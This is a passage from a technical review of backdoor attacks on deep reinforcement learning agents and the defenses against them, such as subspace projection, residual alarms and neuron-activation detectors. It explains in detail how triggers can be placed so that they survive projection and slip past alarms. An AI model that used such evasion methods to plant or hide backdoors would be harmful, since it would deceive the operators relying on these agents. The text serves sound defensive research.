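The 28th byte is zero in every clean observation, so its product with any other byte is also zero, and row 28 and column 28 of M̂ contain only zeros. That byte's direction is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, and every eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue has a zero in the 28th position. If the defender keeps only the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, the projection resets the byte to zero whatever the attacker writes there.

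This works even with a single clean sample, but more samples are needed to preserve the rest of the observation. Each sample adds at most one direction to M̂, so n samples produce at most n positive eigenvalues. Clean Boxing observations vary in 24 directions. With 10 samples, the defender finds at most 10 of them, and the projection deletes the rest along with the trigger. The agent would then play badly because it would be missing the boxers' positions or other useful information.

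The defender could make up the number by adding 14 of the directions with eigenvalue 0, but M̂ contains no information about which to choose, and some could include the trigger's byte. If the defender uses too few directions instead, the two subspaces have different dimensions, and a lemma in *Spectral Clustering Based on Local PCA* (2013) shows that ‖P − P̂‖ is then exactly 1, its maximum. With B = L = 1 and γ = 0.99, the theorem's bound on the estimation error would be 10,000, although no return can exceed 100.

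All clean observations lie within a 24-dimensional subspace, so 24 linearly independent clean samples (none is a linear combination of the others) span it exactly. Once the defender has these samples, the estimation error and the discarded variance are both zero, and the policy behaves as if the attacker were absent.

The original TrojAI trigger would have been a harder test. Karra and colleagues added 100 to every number in the observation, wrapping around to zero after 255. This changes the clock, scores and positions, which all vary in clean play, so part of the trigger would lie in E and survive the projection.

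### The bound in numbers

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, every return lies between 0 and 100, so the bound on the defense's loss is informative only when it is below 100. If L = 1, the approximation error is 10,000√τ, which is less than 100 only if τ is below 0.0001.

That is very little variance. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and one pixel is white in one clean screen out of 10,000 and black in the rest. Its variance is about 0.0001, so deleting that pixel alone would use up the whole allowance.

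An L of 1 is also optimistic for an ordinary network. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, searched for the small input changes that most affected standard networks trained to play Pong, and found that L was at least 738 on average over four networks. This figure is only a rough guide, because they measured changes in the output with a different norm from the theorem's and Pong is not Breakout. But with L = 738, the discarded variance would have to be below about 0.0000000002. Changing the units doesn't help, because measuring brightness from 0 to 255 divides L by 255 but multiplies √τ by the same amount.

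In the experiments, Bharti and colleagues kept every direction with an eigenvalue of at least 10⁻¹⁰. In Breakout this left about 8,224 directions to delete, with a combined variance of at most 0.0000008. If we treat the estimated eigenvalues as the true ones, the approximation error is at most about 9 with L = 1, which would be a useful guarantee, but it could be as high as 6,700 with L = 738. Bharti and colleagues don't report L for their networks, so we can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

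Keeping so many directions also makes the theorem's sample requirement harder to meet. The requirement grows with 1/g², and the eigengap g can't be larger than λ_d, the smallest eigenvalue kept. A defender who lowers the cutoff to reduce the approximation error may therefore need far more samples to control the estimation error.

The following table compares the sample requirement with the experiments. The requirement is calculated for an error of ε = 10, a tenth of the largest possible return, and a failure probability of 5%. Every other factor, including C, is set to 1, which is generous because λ₁/g is never less than 1 and is usually much larger.

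| | Boxing | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the observation, D | 32 | 28,224 |
| Dimensions kept, d | 24 | about 20,000 |
| Samples required by the abstract's formula | 32 million | 28 billion |
| Samples required by the full theorem | 860 million | 560 trillion |
| Samples required without the unnecessary factor d | 36 million | 28 billion |
| Samples used to test different values of d | 40 | 32,768 |

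The real requirement for Breakout is probably higher still because of K. The ball is small and rarely returns to exactly the same place, so some pixels may be white in only one screen out of 10,000. By the standard definition of K, one such pixel makes K at least 33, so K⁴ is more than a million.

The theorem also relies on n being much larger than D. The full bound on the error in M̂ has a second term, proportional to (D + log(2/p))/n, which the proof drops because it is negligible for large n. With 40 samples in 32 dimensions, or 32,768 samples in 28,224 dimensions, the dropped term is about as large as the one the proof keeps.

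The defense does not necessarily need trillions of samples, because the theorem covers the worst case, in which clean states have some variance in every direction and the defender must separate large variances from small ones statistically. In Boxing, the variance in the deleted directions is zero, so no such separation is needed. The experiments succeed for this simpler reason, and they offer little evidence about the harder cases the theorem was designed for.

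### The two Atari experiments

Bharti and colleagues trained both backdoored agents themselves. For the Boxing agent they used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and a four-layer network with 18 possible actions. For Breakout they followed the TrojDRL scheme, with the 6×6 square as the trigger.

To get independent samples, they ran n clean episodes and took one state from each. They tried 1 to 24 samples in Boxing and 2,048 to 36,864 in Breakout. At each setting they averaged the returns of 20 episodes, five from each of four independent trials. In both games the sanitized policy did better with more samples, and with enough of them it performed as well with the trigger present as the backdoor policy did without the trigger.

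The number of samples needed is consistent with the dimension of the clean subspace, since a defender needs at least 24 samples to span 24 directions and at least 20,000 to span 20,000. For Breakout, that means playing tens of thousands of separate games if each one supplies a single state. The researchers found that about 2n correlated samples worked as well in these two games, so a defender can take many states from the same game and play considerably fewer of them.

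The plots compare the sanitized policy in triggered play with the original policy in clean and triggered play, but they omit the sanitized policy in clean play. This makes no difference in Boxing, where the projection removes the trigger entirely, so the policy receives the same input in both cases. In general, though, a defender would want to know the sanitized policy's scores with and without the trigger.

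### Choosing how many directions to keep

The theorem assumes that the defender knows d, but in practice the defender has to choose it from the eigenvalues of M̂. Bharti and colleagues plotted these on a logarithmic scale and looked for the first major drop, which came after dimension 24 in Boxing and near dimension 20,000 in Breakout.

They then tested other values of d, using 40 samples in Boxing and 32,768 in Breakout. Returns under attack fell when d was too low or too high.

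If d is too low, the projection deletes information that the policy needs. The method ranks directions by how much the observations vary along them, which is a poor guide to how much they matter for the game. The Breakout ball covers only a few pixels that are each rarely lit, so it adds little variance, but the agent can't play without it. This may partly explain why the clean subspace has to be so large.

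If d is too high, the projection lets part of the trigger through. Boxing has eight directions with no variance. The four copies of the unused byte account for four of them, and the others could come from a second unused byte or from fixed relationships between the remaining values. If the defender sets d to 28 and the four extra directions point at random within those eight dimensions, half of the trigger's squared length gets through on average. At d = 32, the projection leaves the observation unchanged.

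A rule for choosing d can go wrong even when the eigenvalues have an obvious drop. Uddin and colleagues choose the point with the largest difference between consecutive singular values. If the values were 100, 40, 10, 9 and 0, this rule would keep only the first direction, because the largest drop is from 100 to 40. A defender who used a logarithmic plot would keep four directions, because the plot would show the drop from 9 to 0 much more clearly. A fixed cutoff such as 10⁻¹⁰ also keeps four here, but it depends on the units, because changing the brightness scale from 0–1 to 0–255 multiplies every eigenvalue by 65,025.

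Even with the right value of d, the projection leaves many directions an attacker could use. The safe subspace contains 75% of the dimensions in Boxing and about 71% in Breakout, so a trigger pointing in a random direction would keep, on average, the same share of its squared length after the projection. The defense worked in these tests because the triggers were in parts of the observation that stay constant in clean play.

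### Computing cost

The defender computes the eigenvectors once, before deployment, and the amount of computation grows with D³. Each step then requires multiplying the observation by a D×D matrix, which takes D² multiplications. That is only 1,024 for Boxing but about 797 million for Breakout, where the matrix takes up about 3.2 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

A defender can reduce the work by calculating the part of the observation to delete and subtracting it. With 8,224 directions to delete in Breakout, that takes about 464 million multiplications per step. Doubling the width and height of the screen still multiplies D by 4, the number of multiplications per step by 16, and the computation needed to find the eigenvectors by 64. When Vyas and colleagues ran the method on Breakout, it took several days, longer than training the agent.

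## Triggers that survive the projection, 2021 to 2026

The theorem behind the projection covers only triggers that lie in E⊥, but the attacker chooses the trigger. An attacker can change something that varies constantly in clean play, such as an object's position or a signal's strength. Most of that trigger may then lie in the safe subspace, where the projection leaves it in place.

### Triggers that the environment can produce

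Ashcraft and Karra proposed in-distribution triggers in 2021, a year before the projection defense appeared. The patch in TrojDRL works only if the attacker can edit observations before they reach the agent, but an attacker can create an in-distribution trigger such as a cross of lava just by arranging the lava in the environment. Ashcraft and Karra also expected these triggers to be harder to detect, because detectors typically look for anomalies.

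One example involves no unusual observation. In the game Pursuit, a team of agents has to surround a moving target. One agent was retrained with a reward for being one step away from completing the capture and a penalty for completing it. It learned to reach that position often without completing the capture. Any team that plays well also reaches that position, so ordinary testing would probably expose this backdoor. A stealthy attacker needs a pattern that is easy to arrange but very unlikely to appear by accident.

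Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoors in DRL*, built three environments with in-distribution triggers and a fourth with an out-of-distribution trigger. In Randomized LavaWorld, ten lava squares are placed randomly in a grid, and the trigger is a cross of five lava squares. In Colorful Memory, the agent sees a ball or a key, walks down a corridor and has to pick the matching object at the far end. Each wall square has one of six colors, chosen at random, and a particular sequence of nine colors makes the agent pick the wrong object. In Modified Safety Gymnasium, a simulated robot car has to reach a green circle and avoid a red one while blocks move around it. The car drives to the red circle when two blocks hold fixed positions relative to it.

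| Environment | Triggered episodes in which the backdoor worked | Backdoored agents that learned the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld | 93% | 13.4% |
| Colorful Memory | 100% | 67.2% |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 98% | 99.6% |
| LavaWorld (out-of-distribution trigger) | 98% | 53.8% |

The middle column covers only selected, successful agents, except in Modified Safety Gymnasium. The last column counts the agents that reached 95% success on the triggered task in larger experiments with more triggers and settings. Most attempts in Randomized LavaWorld failed, but an attacker can train many agents and release one that works.

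The rarity of the pattern also matters. Nine wall squares with six possible colors can form about 10 million sequences, so the trigger in Colorful Memory will almost never appear by chance. Ashcraft and colleagues also tried a trigger of only three squares, which has 216 possible patterns, so a buyer who ran 1,000 clean episodes would expect to see it about five times. Agents often picked the wrong object when the walls only resembled the trigger, until the researchers added training environments with similar patterns in which the agent had to behave normally.

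In the car environment, any single observation of the blocks is ordinary, but it is unusual for blocks to keep the same position around a moving car. Ashcraft and colleagues acknowledge that the series of observations would almost certainly be out-of-distribution. The projection, like their agents, receives one observation at a time, but a detector that compared several steps might notice the blocks.

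### Why the safe subspace contains them

No one has tested the projection in any of these environments, but its effect is easy to work out in the ideal case, where the defender has collected enough clean data for E to contain every clean observation, as in Boxing. If the environment can produce the triggered observation, E contains it too, and the projection returns it unchanged. Keeping fewer directions might distort the trigger, but it would also distort clean observations.

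The trigger pattern is so rare that the defender may never have seen it, but it often survives the projection anyway, because a subspace contains every linear combination of the observations that span it. Suppose an observation records a column of three bricks from bottom to top, with 1 for a brick that is present and 0 for one that is gone. The ball always removes the lowest brick first, so clean play produces only (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). These four observations vary in all three dimensions, so E is the whole space.

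Now the attacker removes the top brick while the other two are still there. The observation (1, 1, 0) never occurs in clean play, but it equals (1, 1, 1) − (0, 0, 1), so it lies in E and the projection leaves it unchanged. A projection can capture which numbers vary and any fixed linear relationship between them, but not a rule such as "the bottom brick goes first."

### The missing tile in Breakout

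Vyas and colleagues backdoored a Breakout agent in the same way as Bharti and colleagues, but instead of a white square in the corner, the trigger was a missing tile in the wall, much like the missing brick. They then tested the projection against both triggers.

With the white square, the sanitized agent scored better than the original agent did in clean play, but with the missing tile its score stayed low at every sample size. Vyas and colleagues also fixed the sample at 32,768 observations and varied the number of directions kept, up to 28,000 of the 28,224 available. The agent failed throughout, though it improved slightly above 25,000. It probably improved because it received a more accurate picture of the ball and paddle. The projection can't have been removing more of the trigger, because keeping more directions removes less of everything.

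This result is for one trigger in one game. But the pixels of every tile vary in clean play, so there is no obvious reason to expect a different result from another missing tile.

Other attacks may exploit the same weakness without being designed to. The attack in *TooBadRL* (2025), for example, places its trigger in the single input number that most influences the policy, and such a number usually varies in clean play. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) cites failures like the one in Breakout as evidence that defenses based on observations are inherently limited.

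### Measuring how much of a trigger the projection can remove

Vyas and colleagues showed that a trigger could survive the projection, but did not measure how much of it lay in the safe subspace. Uddin and colleagues measured this for a different kind of agent in ORAN-DEFEND, published in July 2026. In an open radio access network (O-RAN), a mobile operator can buy control programs, called xApps, from outside vendors. An xApp receives network measurements and makes decisions, such as how to divide radio capacity, every 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Some xApps are reinforcement learning policies that the operator can neither inspect nor retrain.

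Each observation in the experiments contains eight measurements, including bitrates, error rates and signal strength, for each of the last 20 time steps, or 160 numbers in total. The measurements come from a recorded dataset of network activity, and the researchers rescaled every number to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They estimated the safe subspace from 2,048 clean observations and kept 20 directions.

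ORAN-DEFEND adds an alarm to the projection. If ŝ is the sanitized version of an observation s, the residual score is the length of the part that the projection deleted:

ρ(s) = ‖s − ŝ‖

The alarm threshold is the 99th percentile of this score on clean data, so about 1% of clean observations should exceed it. For an xApp that acts once a second, that means about 36 false alarms an hour. The alarm only notifies the operator and does not affect the projection.

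To describe a trigger Δ, Uddin and colleagues define its "energy fraction":

η = ‖the part of Δ in E⊥‖ / ‖Δ‖

The fraction is 1 if the whole trigger lies in E⊥ and 0 if it all lies in E. Take the earlier two-dimensional example, in which all clean observations lie on the line through (2, 1), and suppose the trigger adds (1, 0). It is the sum of (0.8, 0.4), which lies along the line, and (0.2, −0.4), which is perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part has length √0.2, or about 0.447, and the trigger has length 1, so the energy fraction is 44.7%.

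The projection removes that part and leaves the other, which has a length of about 0.894, so 89% of the trigger's length survives even though the fraction is 45%. The two percentages don't add up to 100 because the parts are at right angles, which means their squared lengths add up instead (0.2 + 0.8 = 1). "Energy" normally means squared length, and by that definition the fraction would be only 20%.

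### Full recovery for triggers built to lie in E⊥

Uddin and colleagues adapted four attacks: TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL, and the inception attack by Rathbun and colleagues, which Uddin's team calls Q-Incept. The attacks poison the training in different ways, but in all four the trigger makes the network's measurements look worse, with lower bitrates and more errors.

In the main experiment, the researchers projected each trigger onto E⊥ before adding it to the observation, during both training and testing. The defense then recovered 100% of the lost return for all four attacks, and the residual score had an AUROC between 0.98 and 1.00.

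The recovery was full largely because the researchers had already discarded the part of the trigger that the projection can't remove. A real attacker has no reason to do this. An attacker with clean data from the same network could estimate E, discard the part of the trigger in E⊥, which the projection removes, and keep the part that gets through.

The task also makes recovery easy. The agent has only two actions, one that maintains the quality of service and one that degrades it, and the researchers subtract a penalty whenever it picks the second. The attacked agent's return was −0.16 in a test with no penalty and −4.91 with a penalty of 0.12 per step. Applied at all 50 steps of an episode and discounted at 0.99, that penalty totals 4.74, which is almost the entire difference, so most of the measured damage comes from the penalty.

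The same action is therefore right in every state, so an agent that ignored its observations and always chose that action would get a perfect score. The experiment shows that the backdoor stopped working, but it can't show whether the projection preserves the information that a more demanding controller would need.

This may explain why recovery remained at 100% with as few as eight clean samples. Uddin and colleagues call these samples "states" in one place and "episodes" in another. Eight states give at most seven directions after subtracting the average, so a defender couldn't estimate 20 directions from them. Eight episodes of 50 steps would supply 400 states.

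### Unrestricted triggers

The more informative experiment adds the whole trigger, without projecting it first. These are the results, with the length left after projection calculated from the energy fraction:

| Attack | Energy fraction | Trigger length left after projection | Return recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 93% | 0.0% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 89% | 0.1% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 74% | 22.1% |
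| BadRL | 98.5% | 17% | 100% |

The projection failed completely against two attacks and recovered less than a quarter of the loss from a third. It succeeded against BadRL, whose trigger was a sparse patch that happened to lie almost entirely in E⊥. The energy fraction can mislead if it is read as the share of the trigger removed. For SleeperNets the fraction was 67.4%, but about three quarters of the trigger's length remained after the projection.

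Uddin and colleagues call the energy fraction the sole predictor of recovery. Recovery rises with the fraction across these four attacks, but that is a small sample, and the fraction doesn't account for the trigger's size. Doubling a trigger doubles the part that survives the projection without changing the fraction. If 17% of the BadRL trigger was too weak to activate the backdoor, a larger trigger in the same direction might still succeed, as long as its values stayed within a plausible range. The defender also can't calculate the fraction without knowing the trigger, so it is useful for studying known attacks but not for telling whether an unknown one would survive the projection.

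The alarm also failed on the three attacks that the projection didn't stop. The residual score had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.62 for these attacks, close to chance. For TrojDRL, triggered observations even had lower scores on average than clean ones.

An attacker's change can lower the residual score because clean observations rarely lie exactly in E. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the true observation is (2.2, 0.6), slightly off the line. Its projection is (2, 1), and its residual score is 0.447. If the attacker adds (−1, 0), the observation becomes (1.2, 0.6), which is exactly on the line. The residual score is now 0, so the altered observation looks more normal than the true one, and the policy receives (1.2, 0.6) instead of (2, 1).

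### Contaminated calibration data

All of this assumes that the defender calibrates the projection on clean data. Uddin and colleagues also tested calibration data in which 10% of the observations contained the trigger, as might happen if an operator recorded a live network during an attack.

A trigger that appears often enough becomes part of the normal variation. For example, a fixed trigger of length 5 that appears in a tenth of the observations, independently of everything else, adds a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 25 = 2.25 along its own direction. If this exceeds the variance of the last direction the defender would otherwise keep, the trigger's direction can enter the estimated safe subspace.

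This seems to have happened with BadRL, where recovery from the unrestricted trigger fell from 99.9% with clean calibration data to 0% with contaminated data. Recovery stayed at 0% for TrojDRL and changed little for SleeperNets, from 7.5% to 6.7%. For Q-Incept it rose from 0% to 33%, which the researchers don't explain. Perhaps the contaminated data pushed out some of the clean directions that had been letting the trigger through.

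When the triggers had been projected onto E⊥ beforehand, recovery stayed at 100% even with contamination. This is odd because the clean and contaminated subspaces were about 79 degrees apart on average, so at most two of the 20 directions could coincide. The contaminated projection probably also removed much of the ordinary signal, which the agent could do without because the right action never changes.

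Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. With clean calibration data, recovery for SleeperNets is 7.5% in the comparison of clean and contaminated data but 22.1% in two other tables. According to the text, every attack in the main experiment lowered the return to about −4.7, but one of the table's values is −3.778. Other differences, such as 99.9% and 100% for BadRL, could be rounding. The broad pattern holds because both SleeperNets figures fall between the complete failures and the complete success, but the inconsistencies make the exact percentages less reliable.

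### Nonlinear alternatives

A neural network can learn that the bottom brick goes first, which a linear projection can't. Uddin and colleagues used only clean observations to train a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct a clean input from a corrupted copy. It compressed each observation to 24 numbers, slightly more than the projection's 20 directions. During deployment, the policy received the reconstruction instead of the original observation.

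The autoencoder recovered 100% of the return lost to the unrestricted triggers for TrojDRL and BadRL, 96.0% for Q-Incept and 94.7% for SleeperNets. Applying the projection afterwards made little difference. The autoencoder needs no examples of triggers, so a defender in the usual position could train one.

Its weakness is again the easy task. On clean observations, the autoencoder's average squared error was 0.124, on a scale where each number has a variance of 1, so it lost about an eighth of the normal variation. An agent that had to choose between several reasonable actions might perform worse because of this loss. The autoencoder should also do less well against a strictly in-distribution trigger, because a good autoencoder will have learned to reproduce triggered observations that the environment can produce by itself.

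The researchers also trained a small neural network to tell clean observations from triggered ones, using features such as ratios between measurements and checks on whether the measurements were physically consistent with each other. It had an AUROC of 1.00 for all four attacks, which shows that the observations contained enough information to reveal the trigger even where the residual score was close to useless.

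An operator who doesn't know the trigger couldn't build this classifier, because they would have no examples labeled as triggered. The paper doesn't say so directly, but the researchers must have had such examples to train and cross-validate it. They kept whole episodes apart for testing, so the classifier had not seen the test episodes, but it had apparently seen the same attack in others.

### The cost of projecting every observation

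The projection changes the agent's input even when there is no attack. Yu and colleagues measured the effect on clean play in 2026 as part of the evaluation of BehaviorGuard, their own defense based on actions. They ran the projection on three Atari games and averaged the scores over 1,000 episodes:

| Game | Clean, no defense | Clean, with projection | Triggered, no defense | Triggered, with projection |
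|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 212.2 | 33.1 | 220.7 |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 281.8 | 114.1 | 428.9 |
| Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 901.5 | 141.2 | 825.1 |

When the trigger was present, the projection recovered between 45% and 52% of the lost return. But it reduced the agent's score in clean play by about half, and by 61% in Space Invaders. In Breakout, the sanitized agent scored almost the same with and without the trigger. The projection apparently neutralized the patch in that game but also removed information that the agent needed to play well.

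In Breakout, the projection lowers the score by 233.1 points in each clean episode and raises it by 187.6 in each triggered one, so it improves the average score only if at least 55% of all episodes are triggered. The thresholds are 58% for Space Invaders and 53% for Seaquest. Attacks in practice would presumably be much rarer. This calculation weights every point equally, though, and a defender who wanted to prevent a car crash might accept worse driving the rest of the time.

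These results look much worse than Bharti and colleagues' results for Breakout. Yu and colleagues blame projecting every observation, but too little calibration data may also have contributed. In their timing test, they calibrated the projection on ten episodes of at most 2,000 steps each. That is at most 20,000 observations, fewer than Bharti and colleagues needed for Breakout. If Yu and colleagues measured the scores with the same ten episodes, a larger sample might have reduced the loss.

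The projection also slowed the agent down. Running 1,000 episodes took 13.75 minutes with no defense and about 77 minutes with the projection, more than five times as long. Estimating the subspace beforehand took about another 56 minutes. Most of the extra time is due to the size of the screen. For the radio measurements in ORAN-DEFEND, which consist of 160 numbers projected onto 20 directions, each projection takes about 6,400 multiplications, compared with hundreds of millions for a Breakout screen.

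## Alarms from neural activations and value estimates, 2023 to 2024

A trigger that survives the projection can do damage only by changing the policy's output, which the network computes from its neurons' activations. Vyas and colleagues therefore looked for the trigger in those activations instead of on the screen. A trigger might also disturb the critic's value estimate, but researchers have studied this far less.

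### Why an ordinary-looking trigger can leave a mark

In a typical policy network, the last hidden layer produces a list of activations, h. The network turns these into one score per action, then converts the scores into probabilities:

z = Wh + b

π = softmax(z)

W and b don't change after training, so two observations that produce the same h also produce the same action probabilities. Even an ordinary-looking trigger must therefore change h to change the probabilities.

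This proves only that the trigger changes the activations. A detector can recognize the change only if clean play rarely produces the new values. Suppose the last layer has two neurons, with values of (1, 4) when the agent should turn and (4, 1) when it should go forward. If a trigger changes (1, 4) to (4, 1), the agent goes forward into danger, but clean play often produces the same values. If the trigger changes (1, 4) to (9, 1), the agent also goes forward, but the first neuron is far outside its normal range.

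The second outcome is plausible because ordinary backdoor training does nothing to keep activations within their normal range, and because the backdoor may have to overcome a strong learned response, such as avoiding lava. But neither guarantees unusual activations. *TMT* (2026), which studies backdoors in robots that follow written instructions, describes attacks in which every movement is plausible but the robot pursues the wrong object. A network could do this with much the same activations it has when someone asks for that object.

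### The lava-crossing experiment

Vyas and colleagues tested the idea in Ashcraft and Karra's lava grid, with the lava cross as the trigger. The positions of the river, its gap and the extra line that can complete the cross change with every episode. The agent sees seven squares ahead and three to each side. Vyas (2025) gives a fuller account of the experiment in a doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and says the cross appeared in more than ten arrangements.

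The researchers trained two agents with PPO, each for 60 million frames in 10 parallel copies of the environment. One learned from normal rewards. For the other, they reversed the rewards whenever the cross was present, giving +1 for moving into lava and −1 for moving toward the goal. In 1,000 episodes without the trigger, both agents reached the goal about 95% of the time.

They then recorded the activations of the 256 neurons in the backdoored agent's actor. They collected 3,682 samples with the goal in view from a thousand episodes, and 3,219 with the cross in view from another thousand. Samples with both in view counted as triggered. The goal is a demanding comparison because the backdoor had made entering the lava as rewarding as reaching the goal, so the network might have responded to the cross and the goal in the same way.

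Some neurons responded very differently to the cross than to the goal. Vyas plots four whose values stayed close to zero when the goal was in view but spread widely when the cross was in view, reaching about −40 in one case. Other neurons hardly changed.

### What the statistical test can show

To check whether the differences could be due to chance, the researchers ran a Mann–Whitney test on each neuron. The test compares every triggered value with every goal value and counts the pairs in which the triggered value is higher. Dividing this count, U, by the total number of pairs gives the AUROC of that single neuron. If the neuron responds identically in both conditions, the expected result is 0.5, with a standard deviation of

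√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of samples in the two groups. With 3,682 and 3,219 samples, the standard deviation is about 0.007. An AUROC of 0.514 is therefore enough to be significant at the 5% level, although a neuron that weak is almost useless for detection.

Nearly all of the 256 neurons passed the test. Vyas attributes this to the large sample and uses the plots as better evidence. The test also assumes independent samples, but these include several steps from the same episode, so it probably overstates the significance.

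A more basic problem with the comparison is that a normally trained network would also respond differently to a green square and a lava cross, because they are different images. The researchers could have isolated the effect of the backdoor by showing the same crosses to the normal agent they had trained, or by showing the backdoored agent near misses, in which the extra line stops one square short of the river. Vyas reports the neuron comparison only for the backdoored agent.

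The unusual activity may come from the backdoor or from the cross itself, and the alarm can catch the trigger either way. But if the network is only reacting to a rare arrangement of lava, other rare, harmless arrangements could also set off the alarm.

### Counting neurons outside their normal range

The detector itself needs only clean data, which the defender collects by running the agent without triggers and recording its activations. Vyas and colleagues used 64 neurons and 10,000 episodes, which Vyas says came to about 50,000 steps. That averages five steps per episode, which seems too few to cross a 7×7 grid, so the recordings may not cover whole episodes.

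For each neuron, the defender sorts the recorded values and chooses a lower and an upper limit. If the limits are the 2% and 98% quantiles of 50,000 values, the 1,000 lowest and the 1,000 highest fall outside them. During deployment, the detector counts the neurons that are outside their own limits:

c = number of neurons i for which hᵢ < lowᵢ or hᵢ > highᵢ

If c exceeds a threshold k, the detector flags the episode. Vyas and colleagues built nine detectors by pairing lower limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2% with upper limits of 98%, 99% and 99.5%. They tried each detector with every threshold from 1 to 80, for a total of 720 settings.

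With the limits at the 2nd and 98th percentiles, each neuron is outside its range on 4% of clean steps, so the expected count on a clean step is 64 × 0.04, or about 2.6. If the neurons varied independently, the count would follow a binomial distribution, and a threshold of 8 would give false alarms on only about 0.1% of clean steps.

Neurons in the same layer share inputs, so they tend to reach extreme values together. This doesn't change the expected count, but it makes high counts much more common. Suppose the 64 neurons form eight groups of eight, and all the neurons in a group always leave their normal range together. The average is still 2.6, but the count exceeds 8 on 3.8% of clean steps, nearly 40 times as often as with independent neurons. If all 64 leave their normal range together, the count is 64 on 4% of clean steps and 0 on the rest, so every threshold from 1 to 63 gives the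 same false positive rate of 4%.

The defender therefore has to set the threshold from the counts that clean play produces, preferably in episodes not used to set the limits, rather than calculate it from the number of neurons.

Checking each neuron separately also misses unusual combinations. In the two-neuron example, clean play produces only (1, 4) and (4, 1). A trigger that produced (4, 4) would go undetected because each neuron would stay within its normal range. A detector that modeled the neurons jointly could catch this, but it would need more clean data.

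It is unclear how Vyas and colleagues computed the count for an episode. Their thresholds run up to 80, but 64 neurons can't give a count above 64 on a single step. They describe 80 as a threshold for a network of 256 neurons, so the count may have included all 256, which would give an expected value of about 10 per clean step. It may instead have been summed over several steps, which would give an expected value of about 13 for 64 neurons over five steps. The thesis is inconsistent on the network's size, with 64-neuron layers and 80 million training steps in the methods chapter but 256 neurons and 60 million frames in the experiment chapter. Reproducing the detector will therefore require the code, which the researchers published as the Alan Turing Institute's *Neural Watchdog*.

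### The reported accuracy

The best detector, which flagged 92% of triggered episodes and 3% of clean ones, used the 2% and 98% limits and had an F1 score of 0.94. The F1 score combines missed attacks and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of triggered episodes flagged, FP the number of clean episodes flagged, and FN the number of triggered episodes missed. With 100 episodes of each kind, the reported rates give 184 / (184 + 3 + 8), or 0.94. The score therefore fits a test with equal numbers of clean and triggered episodes. In deployment, attacks would be much rarer and the same rates would produce a lower F1 score.

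The paper gives the highest AUROC as 0.96 in the introduction and 0.98 in the results. It doesn't explain the difference, and the thesis repeats both figures. The rates of 92% and 3% are consistent with either figure, since they imply an AUROC of at least 0.945 if the curve has the usual shape, bending toward the top left corner. Most of the nine detectors scored above 0.95.

These results come from one backdoored agent, one trigger shape and one small grid. Vyas acknowledges the single environment as a limitation, though the varied positions of the lava and the cross make the test somewhat harder. The researchers had used Breakout to show that a missing tile could get past the projection, but they did not test the activation detector there. An Atari agent encounters many more kinds of situation than an agent in a small grid, so its neurons may have wider normal ranges, which would make a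 trigger's effect harder to detect.

### Choosing the settings without a trigger

Vyas and colleagues set the quantile limits from clean data, but they compared the 720 settings on episodes that included some with the trigger, so a defender who has never seen the trigger can't choose the setting with the best F1 score. The highest of the 720 scores is also likely somewhat too high, since some settings will do well partly by chance. The researchers don't report whether they tested the best setting on new episodes.

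The defender can still choose a threshold that flags, say, 3% of clean episodes. This would control the false positive rate, though the detection rate would be unknown. The choice of quantile limits may not matter much either, since most of the nine pairs gave similar AUROCs.

The choice of neurons could matter more. The paper does not explain how the researchers chose the 64 neurons. Vyas suggests concentrating on neurons whose activations differ most between trigger and goal, because neurons with broad ranges and small differences could cause false alarms. That advice makes sense for a known trigger, but a defender usually has no triggered samples with which to rank the neurons. If the researchers chose the 64 this way, the detector depends on information that the defender lacks.

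### An alarm in time to act

Vyas and colleagues want the detector to work in real time, before the agent does anything dangerous. They argue that averages over whole episodes are too coarse for this, so they compare activations at individual steps. But the published rates of 92% and 3% are for whole episodes and don't measure how early the alarm goes off.

A detector has little time to act in the lava grid. The 1,000 triggered episodes contained 3,219 samples with the cross in view, or about three per episode. An alarm on the first of these might save the agent, but an alarm on the last would probably come as the agent steps into the lava. A detector that adds up its count over an episode could reach 92% and still raise every alarm too late.

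Neural Watchdog already saves activations from every step, so researchers could measure the delay without collecting a new kind of data. They would also need a per-step false positive rate, and keeping the rate at 3% per episode requires a stricter threshold at each step.

An attacker who expected this defense could try to train the network to keep its activations within their normal range, for example by penalizing unusual values. The thesis rules this out by assuming that the attacker can change observations and rewards but not the training algorithm. A vendor who trains and sells the whole agent could also change the algorithm. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, some of the same researchers edited a network's weights after training. Their attack evaded two leading defenses, neither of which was this activation detector.

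### How a trigger changes the critic's estimate

The critic's value estimate is another internal signal, and a simpler one because it is a single number. A trigger that makes the agent fail could raise this estimate just as easily as lower it, because the critic usually learns from the same altered rewards as the policy.

Under the TrojDRL scheme, a trained agent earns +1 on almost every triggered step. Most steps in Breakout earn nothing, so the critic should learn to associate the patch with a higher return. The TrojAI Boxing agent is a more extreme case because its trainers reversed its rewards when the trigger was present. It lost triggered games by an average of about 63 points, which would have counted in training as a gain of 63, more than the 52 it averaged in clean games. A critic that had learned these returns accurately would therefore give a higher value to the triggered games,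 which the agent was losing, than to the clean ones.

In the lava grid, the critic's value estimate might look normal. With γ = 0.99, a state one step away from a reward of +1 has a value of 1, and a state five steps away has a value of about 0.96, whether the reward comes from reaching the goal or from stepping into lava beside a cross. The critic's estimate near a cross would then resemble its estimate near the goal, and only a sudden rise from the previous step could reveal the trigger.

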